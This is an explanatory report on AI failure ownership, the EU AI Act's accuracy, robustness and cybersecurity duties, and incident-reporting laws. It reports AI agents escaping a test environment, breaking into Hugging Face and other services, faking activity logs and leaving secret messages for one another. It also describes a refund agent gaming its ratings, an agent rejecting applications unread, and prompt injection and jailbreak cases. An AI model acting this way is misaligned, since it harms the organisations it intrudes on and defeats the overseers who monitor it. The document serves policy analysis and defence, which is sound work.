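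*The CISO's Expanding AI Mandate* (2026), by IANS, a firm that advises security executives, describes CISOs as emerging leaders of AI governance. This can be true even if few people hold CISOs ultimately responsible, since a CISO can run an AI governance committee while the board answers for the result. But only 49% of organisations in a survey by the consultancy Deloitte reported having a CISO in 2026.

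The people responsible for an AI system don't always control it. An IBM survey of 2,000 technology executives found that two thirds of chief information and technology officers were accountable for AI systems they did not fully control, according to *CIOs are being held accountable for AI they don't fully control* (2026). IBM sells AI and consulting, so it has a commercial interest in this finding, but the finding is consistent with ISACA's account.

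### Four causes of the same wrong refund

Suppose a shop lets its AI customer-service agent refund customers whose parcels are lost. On Monday, a finance clerk notices that the agent issued 40 refunds over the weekend for parcels the carrier had recorded as delivered. The agent used its own valid credentials every time.

The refunds have at least four possible explanations. A stranger may have hidden an instruction in a product review to make the agent approve refunds, and the agent reads that review when customers complain about the product. The agent may have hallucinated a policy of refunding anything that arrives three days late. Customers may have persuaded it, perhaps with a story from an online forum about a driver who leaves parcels at the wrong house. Or the agent may be trying to raise its satisfaction score, because customers who get refunds give it high ratings.

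| Cause | Who might notice first | Evidence needed | Who can fix it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Injected message | Security, if a filter catches the instruction | Everything the agent read, including the review, and other chats that used it | Security removes the review and looks for its author; engineers limit what the agent can do after reading outside text |
| Hallucinated policy | Customer service, when a customer quotes the policy | The policy documents the agent had that day, and repeated runs of the same question | Customer service corrects the documents; engineers check each refund against the carrier's records |
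| Persuasion | Trust and safety, if accounts or stories recur | Full chats, customers' histories and proof of delivery | Trust and safety closes fraudulent accounts; engineers make the agent ask for proof |
| Satisfaction score | Finance, or nobody for weeks | Refunds compared with ratings over many chats, and a trial without the score | Customer service changes the target; developers retrain or reconfigure the agent |

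The list of refunds doesn't let the clerk tell these apart, and the chats may not either. An agent that obeyed a hidden instruction could tell the customer that "our policy allows a refund", just as it would if it had invented the policy. An investigator who has the chat but not the review would probably conclude that the agent hallucinated. Even a large company's records can have such gaps. Outside researchers found that attackers could use Microsoft's Copilot to open files without leaving an entry in the usual audit log, and Microsoft had to analyse over 90 million other security logs to look for victims.

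Persuasion is hard to tell from honest complaints. Some of the parcels may really have gone to the wrong house, in which case the carrier's records are wrong and the refunds were fair. A customer who types "ignore your refund rules" is also persuading the agent, but many security specialists would call this direct prompt injection.

The satisfaction score may be the hardest cause to notice, because the customer-service figures improve while money is lost. To confirm it, investigators would have to find out whether and how the ratings reach the agent. A rating can change what the agent does if it enters the agent's instructions, memory or next round of training, but not if only managers see it.

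A failure can also start with one cause and continue because of another. Todd's *AI Failures Happen When No One is Looking* retells a case that IBM described to CNBC, in which a customer-service agent approved refunds outside company policy for weeks. The website Future Humanism, which tells the same story, says a customer talked the agent into the first refund and then left a good review, and the agent granted more refunds to get more good reviews. Both accounts are second-hand. If they are accurate, persuasion by a customer caused the first refund and the agent's pursuit of good reviews caused the later ones, so a company that assigned failures by cause would have had to move this one to another team partway through.

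Assigning failures by cause therefore fails at the first step. If the clerk sends the shop's refund case to security, the analysts may look for an intruder, find valid credentials and close it. Trust and safety may find 40 unconnected customers with clean records. The responsible AI team may have approved the agent months ago and have no access to the payment system. Each team could correctly report that it found nothing within its remit while the agent kept paying refunds.

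### One owner or shared triage

Whatever the cause, somebody first has to switch off the refund tool or require a person's approval for each payment, save the logs before the system deletes them, and list the affected orders. This favours a single owner for the first hour, who needs the authority to stop the agent more than skill in diagnosis.

Many organisations seem unprepared to halt an AI system quickly. In ISACA's poll, 32% believed they could do so within 60 minutes and 7% said it would take longer. Pausing an agent is not unusual, however. ITPro's *AI agents aren't cutting it in customer service* reports that 74% of respondents in a survey of more than 2,500 industry leaders had shut down or rolled back a customer-service agent. The communications company Sinch commissioned the survey.

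A single owner is less suitable for the steps that follow. *The State of AI Governance 2026*, by the audit firm Schellman, calls a single owner "a single point of failure", because someone who assesses the risk of their own decision has an incentive to see it as low. A single owner may also overlook problems outside their profession. A CISO may give too little attention to a policy the AI invented, and a head of customer service may never think to look for hidden text in a product review.

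Shared triage, where several teams examine the evidence together, reduces both problems, but it costs more and can leave everyone waiting for someone else to decide. Microsoft can afford a response centre and 13 playbooks. At a small retailer, one engineer may also be the security team, and shared triage may mean a phone call between that engineer and whoever knows the refund rules.

It is better to assign responsibility for responding to a failure separately from responsibility for repairing it. One named person stops the agent and keeps the case until it closes, while the teams with the relevant skills look for the cause. The company assigns the repair only after they find it. In the shop, the head of customer service is a reasonable choice to lead the response because she is responsible for refunds. She should not be able to turn the refund tool back on by herself, because every wrong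 payment raised her customer satisfaction figures.

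## Accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity as separate duties in the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024, sets rules for AI systems according to their risk. For high-risk systems, Article 15 requires an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity.

Most chatbots are not high-risk, so Article 15 does not apply to them. Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt explain in *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) that a system is high-risk if it is a regulated product or a safety component of one, or if its provider intends it for one of eight listed areas, such as education or the administration of justice. A shop's refund chatbot normally meets neither condition. A tool that screens job applicants is high-risk because recruitment is on the list.

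Under draft guidelines that the European Commission published in May 2026, a general-purpose AI system counts as high-risk unless its provider explicitly excludes high-risk uses in the instructions, contracts and terms of service. An exclusion in the terms alone is not enough if the other documents show that such uses are feasible and foreseeable.

No provider has to comply with Article 15 yet. The Digital Omnibus, a law that amended the AI Act in July 2026, postponed the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 for the listed areas and to 2 August 2028 for regulated products.

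### The wording of the three duties

*Article 15*, on the Commission's AI Act Service Desk, deals with accuracy mainly in paragraph 3. Providers must state the system's accuracy levels, and how they measured them, in the instructions for use. This works well for image recognition, where testers can compare each answer with a known label. Gardhouse and colleagues object that many tasks given to agents have no single correct answer, such as allocating scarce housing assistance, where an agent has to balance efficiency, fairness and local priorities.

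Paragraph 4 covers robustness. A system must be as resilient as possible to "errors, faults or inconsistencies" in the system or its environment, particularly those caused by interaction with people or other systems. The suggested methods are technical redundancy, such as backups, and plans for failing safely. Developers of systems that keep learning after release must also limit feedback loops, in which biased outputs influence later ones.

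Paragraph 5, on cybersecurity, requires resilience against "attempts by unauthorised third parties to alter their use, outputs or performance" by exploiting vulnerabilities. The threat must therefore involve an unauthorised outsider who tries to change what the system does by exploiting a weakness. The paragraph also lists attacks specific to AI, including poisoned training data and inputs designed to make a model err.

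Nolte, Rateike and Finck (2025), in *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, conclude that under Article 15 robustness concerns unintentional causes and cybersecurity concerns intentional ones. Gardhouse and colleagues interpret robustness to also include deliberate attempts by users or third parties to get around a system's safeguards.

Neither reading specifies how robust a provider's system must be. *Lost in Vagueness* (2025), a paper on assessing robustness under the Act, criticises Article 15 for setting general objectives without metrics or thresholds.

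### The four disputed failures in a recruitment tool

Suppose an employer uses a language model to summarise job applications and rank the applicants, and in one summary the model adds a false two-year gap to a nurse's career history. This hallucination fits most naturally under accuracy, but the provider may have declared an accuracy level only for the rankings. It may also be an "error" under the robustness paragraph. The Act doesn't specify whether "error" covers every wrong output or only the malfunctions that lead to wrong outputs. The cybersecurity paragraph does not apply, because nobody tried to tamper with the system or its outputs.

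Another applicant hides a line of white text in her CV that tells the model to rank her first. This indirect prompt injection fits the cybersecurity paragraph well because she is a third party with no authority to change the ranking, and she exploits the model's inability to separate commands from other text. The paragraph's list of attacks does not name prompt injection, but it is not exhaustive, and prompt injection could fall under "model flaws" or inputs designed to cause a mistake.

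A jailbreak by an authorised user is harder to classify. A recruiter with a valid account might, for example, get the tool to guess which applicants are pregnant, which the provider trained it to refuse to do. She may count as "unauthorised" if the word describes what she does, since nobody authorised her to remove the safeguard, but not if it describes who she is. Calling her a "third party" is still a stretch, because her employer is the provider's customer. Recital 76, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, refers to "malicious third parties", which would also exclude somebody who was only curious.

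Nolte and colleagues place jailbreaks closer to cybersecurity than to robustness. If that is right and the recruiter is not a third party, her jailbreak could fall under neither paragraph. The wider reading of robustness avoids this gap and has some support in the text, because paragraph 4 mentions interaction with people and sets no condition on their intent. In any case, Article 9 requires providers to assess reasonably foreseeable misuse, and Article 26 requires employers to take measures to ensure that staff follow the provider's instructions.

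Suppose the employer replaces the tool with an agent and tells it to fill ten interview slots by Friday. The agent meets the deadline by rejecting the last 200 applications unread. This is not a cybersecurity failure, because there is no attacker. It may not be an accuracy failure either, because the agent may not have made any false statement, which leaves robustness as the remaining duty.

Gardhouse and colleagues think that Article 15 largely does not cover AI systems that pursue goals in unintended ways, because the Act treats robustness mainly as resistance to technical faults. A backup system would not help, since it would have the same goal. Recital 75 gives some support for a broader view, as it calls for technical solutions to prevent or minimise "harmful or otherwise undesirable behaviour" (quoted in *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment*, 2026). That describes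 the agent's conduct well, but a recital can only help interpret an article, not add a duty to it.

Article 9 may fill part of the gap, because it requires providers to manage risks to health, safety and fundamental rights throughout a system's life. It covers only risks that the provider can reasonably reduce through design or technical information. The provider could stop the agent from rejecting unread applications, but only if someone had thought of that risk.

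### General-purpose models and Recital 115

The Act has separate rules for the most capable general-purpose models, which it says may pose "systemic risk", meaning large-scale harm to public health, safety, fundamental rights or society. Article 55 has applied to their providers since 2 August 2025. Providers must test their models, including with adversarial methods, and assess and reduce systemic risks. They must track and report serious incidents, and ensure adequate cybersecurity for the models and their physical infrastructure.

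Cybersecurity has a different focus in Article 55 than in Article 15. For high-risk systems, Article 15 is concerned with whether outsiders can change what the system does. For general-purpose models, the main concern in Article 55 is that somebody will steal the weights and run the model without its safeguards. Nolte and colleagues find no robustness duty in Article 55, so a provider has to treat a jailbreak under that article as a systemic risk, a cybersecurity problem or both, rather than as a robustness failure.

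The AI Act Service Desk's *Recital 115* says that cybersecurity protection against malicious use or attacks should consider "circumvention of safety measures", along with leaks, unauthorised releases and theft. A jailbreak circumvents a safety measure in the ordinary sense of those words, and the recital does not require whoever circumvents the measure to be a third party.

The recital's next sentence makes this less certain. It suggests securing weights, algorithms, servers and data sets with measures such as access controls, which would not train a model to refuse a cleverly worded request. The concern may have been that someone could obtain the weights and retrain the model to remove its refusals. The recital also covers accidental leaks, so cybersecurity in this part of the Act does not always require an adversary.

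### Safety and security mitigations in the Code of Practice

Providers can follow the voluntary General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, to show how they meet these duties. Its Safety and Security chapter covers safety mitigations in Commitment 5 and security mitigations separately in Commitment 6.

Safety mitigations change what a model does or who may use it. They include cleaning the training data, training the model to refuse requests, filtering its inputs and outputs, and releasing it in stages. Under the code, these measures must withstand adversarial pressure, such as jailbreaking. Jailbreak resistance is therefore part of safety in the code, despite the wording of Recital 115.

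Security mitigations are meant to keep the model under its provider's control. ASIS International, a professional association for security managers, describes their purpose as preventing unauthorised release, access or theft. Recital 115 lists these three aims too, but it also includes the circumvention of safety measures, which the ASIS description omits. The code seems to have moved that item to the safety commitment, where engineers who train models to refuse would expect to find it.

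The code requires every provider of these models to assess four systemic risks: loss of control, harmful manipulation, help with cyberattacks, and help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. It therefore treats a model that helps a criminal break into a bank's computer systems as a safety problem, even though the break-in is a security problem for the bank.

Both commitments deal with loss of control. Safety mitigations include training a model not to evade oversight, and techniques that let people follow its reasoning or prevent it from bypassing its safeguards. The security measures must address self-exfiltration, in which a model resembles an insider threat because it copies itself out of its provider's systems.

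Gardhouse and colleagues think the code's safety measures are better suited to handling single harmful requests than an agent that gradually adopts bad strategies over a long task. A filter can block a question about nerve agents, but it is less likely to detect an AI financial adviser that gives individually reasonable answers while slowly steering its client towards a poor investment.

### What the classification changes

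The table compares the duties for high-risk systems with those for models that pose systemic risk.

| Duty | Source of detailed requirements | Possible evidence of compliance | Main supervisor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy and robustness of a high-risk system | Harmonised standards and benchmarks | Conformity with standards, declared accuracy levels | National market surveillance authorities |
| Cybersecurity of a high-risk system | Harmonised standards, the Cyber Resilience Act | Conformity with either, or an EU cybersecurity certificate | National market surveillance authorities |
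| Mitigation of systemic risks from a model | Commitment 5 of the code, among others | Adherence to the code, or another adequate method | European Commission |
| Cybersecurity of a model | Commitment 6 of the code | Adherence to the code, or another adequate method | European Commission |

Harmonised standards are technical standards that European bodies write at the Commission's request. A provider that follows one is presumed to comply with the duties the standard covers.

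Providers of high-risk systems have additional ways to comply with the cybersecurity requirements. They can rely on a certificate from an EU cybersecurity scheme, as Nolte and colleagues describe, or meet the essential requirements of the Cyber Resilience Act, an EU law on the security of digital products. Under Recital 77, the second route does not affect the requirements on accuracy and robustness. A certificate that covers attacks like the recruiter's jailbreak would help the provider show compliance if the jailbreak is a cybersecurity matter, but the provider would need other evidence if it concerns robustness.

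Evidence of compliance is less formal for general-purpose models. Gardhouse and colleagues write that following the Code of Practice creates a presumption of conformity, but the Act's text, reproduced in *Article 55*, reserves that presumption for harmonised standards. According to the code itself, adherence is not conclusive evidence of compliance. Providers that follow neither the code nor a harmonised standard must show the Commission that they have other adequate means of complying.

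Whether the code treats a measure as safety or security also affects how long the requirement lasts. Security mitigations protect a model until its provider publishes the weights or securely deletes them, since there is then nothing left to steal. If jailbreak resistance fell under the security commitment, that requirement would presumably end on publication too. Under the safety commitment, before publishing the weights, the provider still has to consider how easily users could remove the model's refusals.

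Which authority supervises an AI provider depends much more on whether the rules concern a system or a model than on whether the failure is one of safety or security. National authorities supervise most high-risk systems, while the Commission supervises general-purpose models through its AI Office. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to demand documents from model providers, evaluate their models and require them to restrict or withdraw a model. It can also fine providers up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Providers of models that were on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

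A failure can involve both levels. If the recruitment agent's behaviour comes from the way another company trained the underlying model, a national authority may discover the problem but have no direct power over the training. The Commission has power over the model's provider, but only if the model falls under the general-purpose rules, and it may never learn that the 200 applications went unread. Separate rules, with their own definitions and deadlines, determine when an AI failure must be reported to an authority.

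### The UK's code for the cybersecurity of AI

The UK government's Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI, published in January 2025, has a narrower subject. The code is voluntary and has 13 principles, covering a system from its design to the disposal of its data and models. It gives data poisoning and indirect prompt injection as examples of security risks that distinguish AI from other software. It does not cover systems that academics build only for research and will not deploy.

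The white text in the applicant's CV would be a typical concern under this code, but the nurse's invented career gap would fall outside it because none of the principles requires a minimum level of accuracy. Operators following the code would monitor a system for unexpected behaviour, and might discover that an agent was rejecting applications unread. But the monitoring is for security, so an operator who established that nobody had attacked the agent could close the case without fixing the agent.

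As with the Coalition for Secure AI's charter, a company needs other guidance for the failures that the code leaves out.

### Whether the law should name safety separately

*For Policy's Sake*, a forum post by a lawyer who works on AI governance at a large European company, argues that regulators too often put safety and security in one category. The lawyer wants regulation to name safety explicitly and to encourage work on alignment, interpretability (understanding how a model reaches its outputs) and control. A system that nobody can hack may still give dangerous medical advice, so security alone may not achieve the Act's stated purpose of protecting health, safety and fundamental rights.

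The post also warns that vague duties encourage superficial compliance. Because the Act does not define "sufficient" transparency, a provider could offer plausible explanations of a model's outputs without examining how the model produced them. The same reasoning applies to security. A company required to make its AI "safe and secure" could commission a test of its defences against hackers, obtain a certificate and claim to have met the whole duty without measuring how often its recruitment tool invents facts.

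Article 15 already prevents the crudest version of this problem, because it names accuracy and robustness alongside cybersecurity. A provider with a perfect security certificate would still have to declare how accurate its tool is. The post blurs this distinction by describing all three as "core AI Security obligations". A company's managers may read the article the same way if a lawyer who specialises in AI governance can.

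The practical concern, which is stronger than the legal one, is that a provider with a limited budget has good reason to spend it on cybersecurity before robustness. Established tests and certificates let the provider prove that it has met the cybersecurity duty, whereas Article 15 sets no threshold for robustness. Adding the word "safety" to the Act would not change that incentive, but measurable requirements for robustness might.

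Naming safety would not settle what it covers, either. The post classifies jailbreaks and self-exfiltration as security problems, while the EU's code treats jailbreak resistance as a safety mitigation. A company that followed the post's definitions could therefore assign jailbreaks to its security team and leave them out of the safety work the code expects.

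## Whether an AI agent's intrusion must be reported

Incident reporting laws require companies to report certain failures to an authority, and each law has its own test for which failures count. In July 2026, agents built on OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Hugging Face's duties were fairly clear, since duties under data protection law don't depend on who or what the intruder was. Whether OpenAI had to report anything was much less clear.

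### How the Hugging Face breach became public

Hugging Face announced the intrusion on 16 July without knowing who was behind it. According to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), an autonomous agent system had reached a limited set of internal datasets and several of the company's credentials. The company had told law enforcement and was still checking whether the intruder had reached customers' or partners' data.

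Five days later, OpenAI (2026) identified the agents as its own. They had escaped from a closed test environment and broken into Hugging Face's systems to get the answers to a test of hacking skills. On 28 July OpenAI added that the agents had also used exposed credentials to enter four accounts on four other services, and a few more accounts during other tests. It was notifying the owners of those services directly.

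On 5 August, at the Black Hat security conference, two OpenAI employees reconstructed the events. On 26 August, OpenAI published a 37-page technical report, and two independent research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, published a 91-page analysis (Fortune, *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face*, 2026).

OpenAI limited what the outside researchers could examine. Fortune reports that they covered 7 to 13 July, while Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, reports that they covered 26 June to 13 July. Mission Local also reports that the researchers agreed not to examine OpenAI's safeguards or how well the company had investigated and fixed the failure.

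These limits matter legally because most reporting deadlines start when a company becomes aware of an incident, and the published accounts of when OpenAI became aware are hard to reconcile. OpenAI wrote in July that its own security team discovered the unusual activity. According to a legal analysis on Mondaq, OpenAI became aware only after Hugging Face's announcement. Drawing on the Black Hat talk, Willison (2026) found in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* that OpenAI learned it was responsible when it asked for some credentials to be revoked and was told they already had been.

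Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI failed to act on several earlier signs that its models were breaking out of their test environments, and Mission Local dates the first irregular activity OpenAI detected to May. These accounts may all be true, since a company can know that its agents are misbehaving without knowing whom they have attacked.

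### What Hugging Face had to report

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) and its UK counterpart define a personal data breach as a breach of security in which personal data is lost, destroyed or changed, or is accessed or disclosed without permission. The breach can be "accidental or unlawful", and, as the analysis on Mondaq points out, the definition has never required a human perpetrator.

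The controller, the organisation that decides why and how to use the data, must tell the data protection authority promptly, normally within 72 hours of learning of the breach. It can supply details in stages, so it has no reason to wait until it knows whether the intruder was a person or an agent. It doesn't have to report a breach that is unlikely to put anyone's rights and freedoms at risk.

Hugging Face is based in the United States, but the GDPR also applies to foreign companies that offer services to people in the EU. The agents reached five customer datasets, according to *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* (Dubach, 2026), a post on a personal blog. Whether Hugging Face had to notify anyone depends mainly on whether those datasets contained personal data, such as photographs of faces. A dataset of computer code might not contain any.

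For customers' datasets, Hugging Face may have been a processor, a company that handles data on somebody else's behalf. A processor has to tell the controller, here the customer, which then decides whether to notify the authority. If a hospital had stored patients' records in one of the five datasets, the hospital would have had to report to the authority that another company's agents had broken into Hugging Face's servers.

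Hugging Face reported an earlier breach to both law enforcement and data protection authorities, according to TechRadar's *Hugging Face reveals "unauthorized access" to AI model hosting platform*. The company's July 2026 announcement mentions only law enforcement. Hugging Face may have found no affected personal data by then, or it may have notified a data protection authority without announcing it.

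NIS2, an EU directive on the cybersecurity of important sectors, sets separate reporting deadlines that apply even if no personal data is involved. An organisation within its scope must send an early warning of a significant incident within 24 hours of becoming aware of it, a fuller notification within 72 hours and a final report within a month. NIS2 too applies whether the attacker is a human or an AI system.

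The United States has narrower rules. Each state has its own law on breaches of personal data, usually limited to sensitive kinds such as Social Security numbers. The Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act of 2022 (CIRCIA) will require companies in critical infrastructure to report a substantial cyber incident to CISA within 72 hours, but only once CISA's final rule takes effect. CISA proposed the rule in 2024 and later moved its target date for the final version to May 2026.

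Listed companies must also inform investors. Item 1.05 of the Securities and Exchange Commission's (SEC) Form 8-K requires a company to disclose a cybersecurity incident within four business days of deciding that it is material. The SEC treats accidental occurrences as unauthorised, so an agent's accidental intrusion can count. Hugging Face and OpenAI were both private in July 2026, so the rule did not apply to them. If OpenAI had been listed, it might have had to disclose the incident as a victim, because the agents also exploited weaknesses in its own research systems on their way out.

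### What OpenAI had to report in Europe

OpenAI disclosed the breach publicly, but that doesn't necessarily satisfy a reporting law. NIST's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), slides from its May workshop, defines incident reporting as formally notifying a designated government body within a set period.

Under Article 55 of the AI Act, a company whose general-purpose model poses systemic risk must tell the European Commission's AI Office about any serious incident "without undue delay", and must also tell national authorities where appropriate. Unlike most rules on cyber incidents, the article places the duty on the company that made the model, even if somebody else suffered the harm.

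The Act defines a serious incident by its consequences. The incident must lead, directly or indirectly, to one of the following:

- a death or serious harm to a person's health
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- an infringement of legal duties that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

Hugging Face had to rebuild servers and replace credentials, which was expensive but hard to call serious harm to property. The third consequence is a more plausible ground for reporting, because EU law treats the protection of personal data as a fundamental right. OpenAI's duty to report might therefore depend on whether the datasets contained personal data, which Hugging Face was in a better position to know.

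The Code of Practice for general-purpose models, which OpenAI has signed, fits the breach better. act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* lists the code's deadlines, including five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, a category that covers cyberattacks and the theft of model weights. If OpenAI became aware of the breach when Hugging Face announced it on 16 July, the five days ran out on 21 July, the day OpenAI went public. But the code sets these deadlines for serious incidents, so a breach arguably must first meet the Act's definition of a serious incident, which doesn't mention cybersecurity.

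A first report under the code covers the dates, the harm, the chain of events, the model involved and the provider's response, as far as the provider knows them. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025) adds that the provider then sends updates every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of the incident's resolution. The final report must also analyse the root cause and describe any safeguards that failed.

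Küsters argues in *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident* that the breach probably falls outside the AI Act's reporting rules. Article 2(8) exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, and he reads Article 55 as applying only to models already on the market. OpenAI was running an internal test and has described the more capable of the two models as a research prototype that it never meant to release.

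This argument is strong for the prototype but weaker for the other model, GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI did not describe as unreleased. The exemption also does not cover testing in real-world conditions. Hugging Face's servers were in the real world, though a lawyer could say that this exclusion is irrelevant because OpenAI had not planned such a test. According to act legal, the code's obligations apply throughout a model's life, not only after release. An authority could therefore argue that a report is required, though a provider could reasonably contest this.

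The European Commission has not settled whether an AI agent's intrusion must be reported. Its draft guidance on serious incidents deals with high-risk systems and leaves out reports under Article 55 (European Commission, 2025). In November 2025 the Commission published a template for reports on general-purpose models, which providers can fill in without admitting wrongdoing, but it is of little use to a company that doesn't know whether it has to report. Küsters wants the Commission to explain how providers should report incidents that arise in tests before release.

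OpenAI has reported a different incident to the Commission. Its agents occupied a disused German-language wiki for two months in the spring of 2026 and exchanged messages there in about 18,000 posts. TNW's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* reports that a Commission spokesperson confirmed the filing but would not say when OpenAI sent it. OpenAI publicly confirmed the incident on 5 September, and Reuters found that OpenAI's leadership had known about it for weeks.

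TNW points out that nobody stole anything from the wiki and there was no demonstrated harm, so it isn't obvious which of the code's deadlines applied. OpenAI may have concluded that the law required a report, or sent one as a precaution. The incident became known through outside researchers. The code requires signatories to monitor media reports and research for incidents and to give third parties a way to report them, which could help identify incidents that the provider's own monitoring misses.

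### What OpenAI had to report in California and New York

California's SB 53 requires frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable models, to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) finds that New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 define the term the same way.

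The definition has four categories, and three of them require actual harm. Theft of model weights and loss of control of a model count only if they result in death or bodily injury. Another category covers catastrophes, such as death or serious injury to more than 50 people or damage of over $1 billion. A thief could therefore copy a frontier model's weights without creating a duty to report under any of these three.

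The remaining category doesn't require harm. It applies if a model uses deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring. The model must do this outside an evaluation designed to elicit such behaviour, and in a way that shows "materially increased catastrophic risk". Arnold and Llerena consider whether the breach met each condition.

The deception condition was the most uncertain at the time. The agents may only have used every available means to solve their task, and nobody outside OpenAI knew whether they had tried to hide what they were doing. The condition about evaluations was easier to meet, because OpenAI was testing hacking skills and had not designed the test to provoke an attack on a real company. Arnold and Llerena think the last condition would be the hardest to meet, since the breach injured nobody and did limited financial damage.

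The state reached the same conclusion. At a hearing in the California legislature on 10 August, Jonathan Snow of the Office of Emergency Services testified that the breach "did not meet the threshold" for a report. METR's findings came out 16 days later. According to Mission Local, the agents had left secret messages for one another and faked parts of their own activity logs. Faked logs are good evidence of deception against a developer's monitoring, but they don't establish whether the catastrophic risk had increased. The office could therefore have reached the same conclusion even with METR's report.

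The office told Mission Local that SB 53 "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable". That is a sensible limit for a law about catastrophes. The state would learn nothing about an AI company's models from the theft of an employee's laptop, for example. Arnold and Llerena object that the conditions are circular, because the state needs information to judge whether an incident involved deception or increased risk, and reports are meant to provide that information. This seems right for the fourth category. A developer that is unsure whether its model deceived it can decide that it did not, and the state may never learn of the doubt.

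They recommend that the duty to report depend on whether an incident is likely to change the government's or the public's understanding of the risks. An unexpected escape from a test environment would clearly qualify. But this standard is also vague, because a developer would have to guess what an official would find surprising. Their proposal to let an agency refine the scope through rules would help, since the agency could publish a list of examples and change it every year.

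A report under SB 53 would have told the public little in any case. Arnold and Llerena write that existing state laws require little more than a date and a short summary, and the enacted text exempts the reports from public records requests. OpenAI voluntarily disclosed much more. Large developers must also send the same office periodic summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from using models internally, according to Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* page, but that requirement doesn't cover the incidents themselves.

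California's attorney general has opened an investigation into the breach, and OpenAI has asked the state to strengthen SB 53, according to TNW's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 53, believes his earlier bill, SB 1047, would have covered the breach. The governor vetoed that bill in 2024.

The RAISE Act could not have required a report in July 2026, because it takes effect on 1 January 2027. From then on, developers will have 72 hours to report an incident to New York, compared with 15 days in California. Both laws define a reportable incident the same way, so the RAISE Act would not have covered the Hugging Face breach even if it had been in force.

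### The reporting rules compared

The deadlines in the table are the latest permitted dates, and several of the laws expect companies to report sooner if they can.

| Rule | Who reports | Trigger | Recipient | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR | Controller | Personal data breach, unless a risk to people is unlikely | Data protection authority | 72 hours from awareness, where feasible |
| NIS2 | Organisations in covered sectors | Significant incident | National authority or response team | 24 hours for a warning, 72 hours for a notification, a month for the final report |
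| CIRCIA (once the final rule applies) | Covered companies in critical infrastructure | Substantial cyber incident | CISA | 72 hours from a reasonable belief that it occurred |
| SEC Item 1.05 | Listed companies | Material cybersecurity incident | Investors, through a public filing | Four business days from the finding that it is material |
| AI Act, Article 73 | Providers of high-risk systems | Serious incident | National market surveillance authority, in some cases the AI Office | 15 days; 10 for a death; two for critical infrastructure or a widespread infringement |
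| AI Act, Article 55, with the Code of Practice | Providers of models with systemic risk | Serious incident | AI Office and, as appropriate, national authorities | Two days for critical infrastructure; five for a cybersecurity breach; 10 for a death; 15 for other serious harm |
| SB 53 (California) | Frontier developers | Critical safety incident | Office of Emergency Services | 15 days; 24 hours if there is imminent danger to life |
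| RAISE Act (New York, from 2027) | Large frontier developers | Critical safety incident | Office within the Department of Financial Services | 72 hours |

The first four rules mainly protect data and computer systems, and they apply to the organisation whose data or systems an intruder reached. The others apply to whoever made the AI, and most of their triggers are physical injuries or large losses. An agent that quietly enters another company's servers can create a duty for the victim under the first group and none for the developer under the second. (The US agencies' October guidance on control incidents is closer to such a case, but it is voluntary.)

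Both the company behind an AI agent and the company it breaks into may have duties after an intrusion. Legal 500's *Responding To AI-Driven Cyber Incidents* (2026) warns that a rogue agent can create liability for the organisation that developed or deployed it as well as for its target. It advises companies to check their exposure under privacy, product safety and cybersecurity reporting rules, and to preserve the agent's logs, prompts and messages to other agents. Without those records, a developer could fail to establish what its agent did in time to meet a reporting deadline.

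### The Medicare portal and the Spanish notification

Victims who don't notice an intrusion may also learn of it late. An AI agent accessed a Medicare portal on 18 June 2026, and Australia received notice on 10 September, 84 days later. That is 28 times the 72 hours allowed under the GDPR and more than five times the period allowed in California.

But those comparisons don't prove that anyone broke a law. Australia's rules on data breaches apply to the organisation that holds the personal information. It must notify the privacy regulator and the people affected if a breach is likely to cause serious harm, and it has 30 days to assess a suspected breach. If the portal's operator first heard of the access in September, its 30 days started then. If the agent saw no personal information, these rules did not require notification.

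The delay shows a weakness in making the victim responsible for reporting. An agent that logs in with working credentials can look like an ordinary user to the organisation whose system it enters, while its developer may have a record of every step it took. Under the GDPR and the Australian rules, a developer that doesn't hold or control the data has no duty to tell the organisation that does. OpenAI notified the owners of the four other services its agents had entered, but a less careful company might not have.

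In Spain, an organisation noticed a breach and reported it to the country's data protection agency, attributing it to an AI agent running on a known language model. A news round-up on Mondaq describes the report as the first of its kind to a major European regulator. The organisation claims that the agent searched for flaws, logged in, changed personal data and reached invoices. The agency has not investigated or verified these claims.

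If the data was changed as claimed, the organisation had to notify the agency unless the change was unlikely to put anyone at risk. The involvement of an AI agent didn't affect that duty. The GDPR requires the victim to describe the breach, its likely consequences and the measures taken, but not to identify the attacker. The round-up suggests that naming an AI agent may lead a regulator to look more closely at the victim's own security. But a company with weak passwords may still prefer to blame a sophisticated AI agent.

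It is also unclear from the notification who, if anyone, directed the agent. A criminal may have told it to attack, which would make this an ordinary crime committed with a newer tool. Or the agent may have gone beyond a harmless task, as OpenAI's agents did. The Spanish agency can handle the breach without knowing which happened, but anyone counting misbehaving agents would need to know, as would the company that made the model. The GDPR doesn't require the victim to tell that company.

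### Harmful answers that touch no protected data

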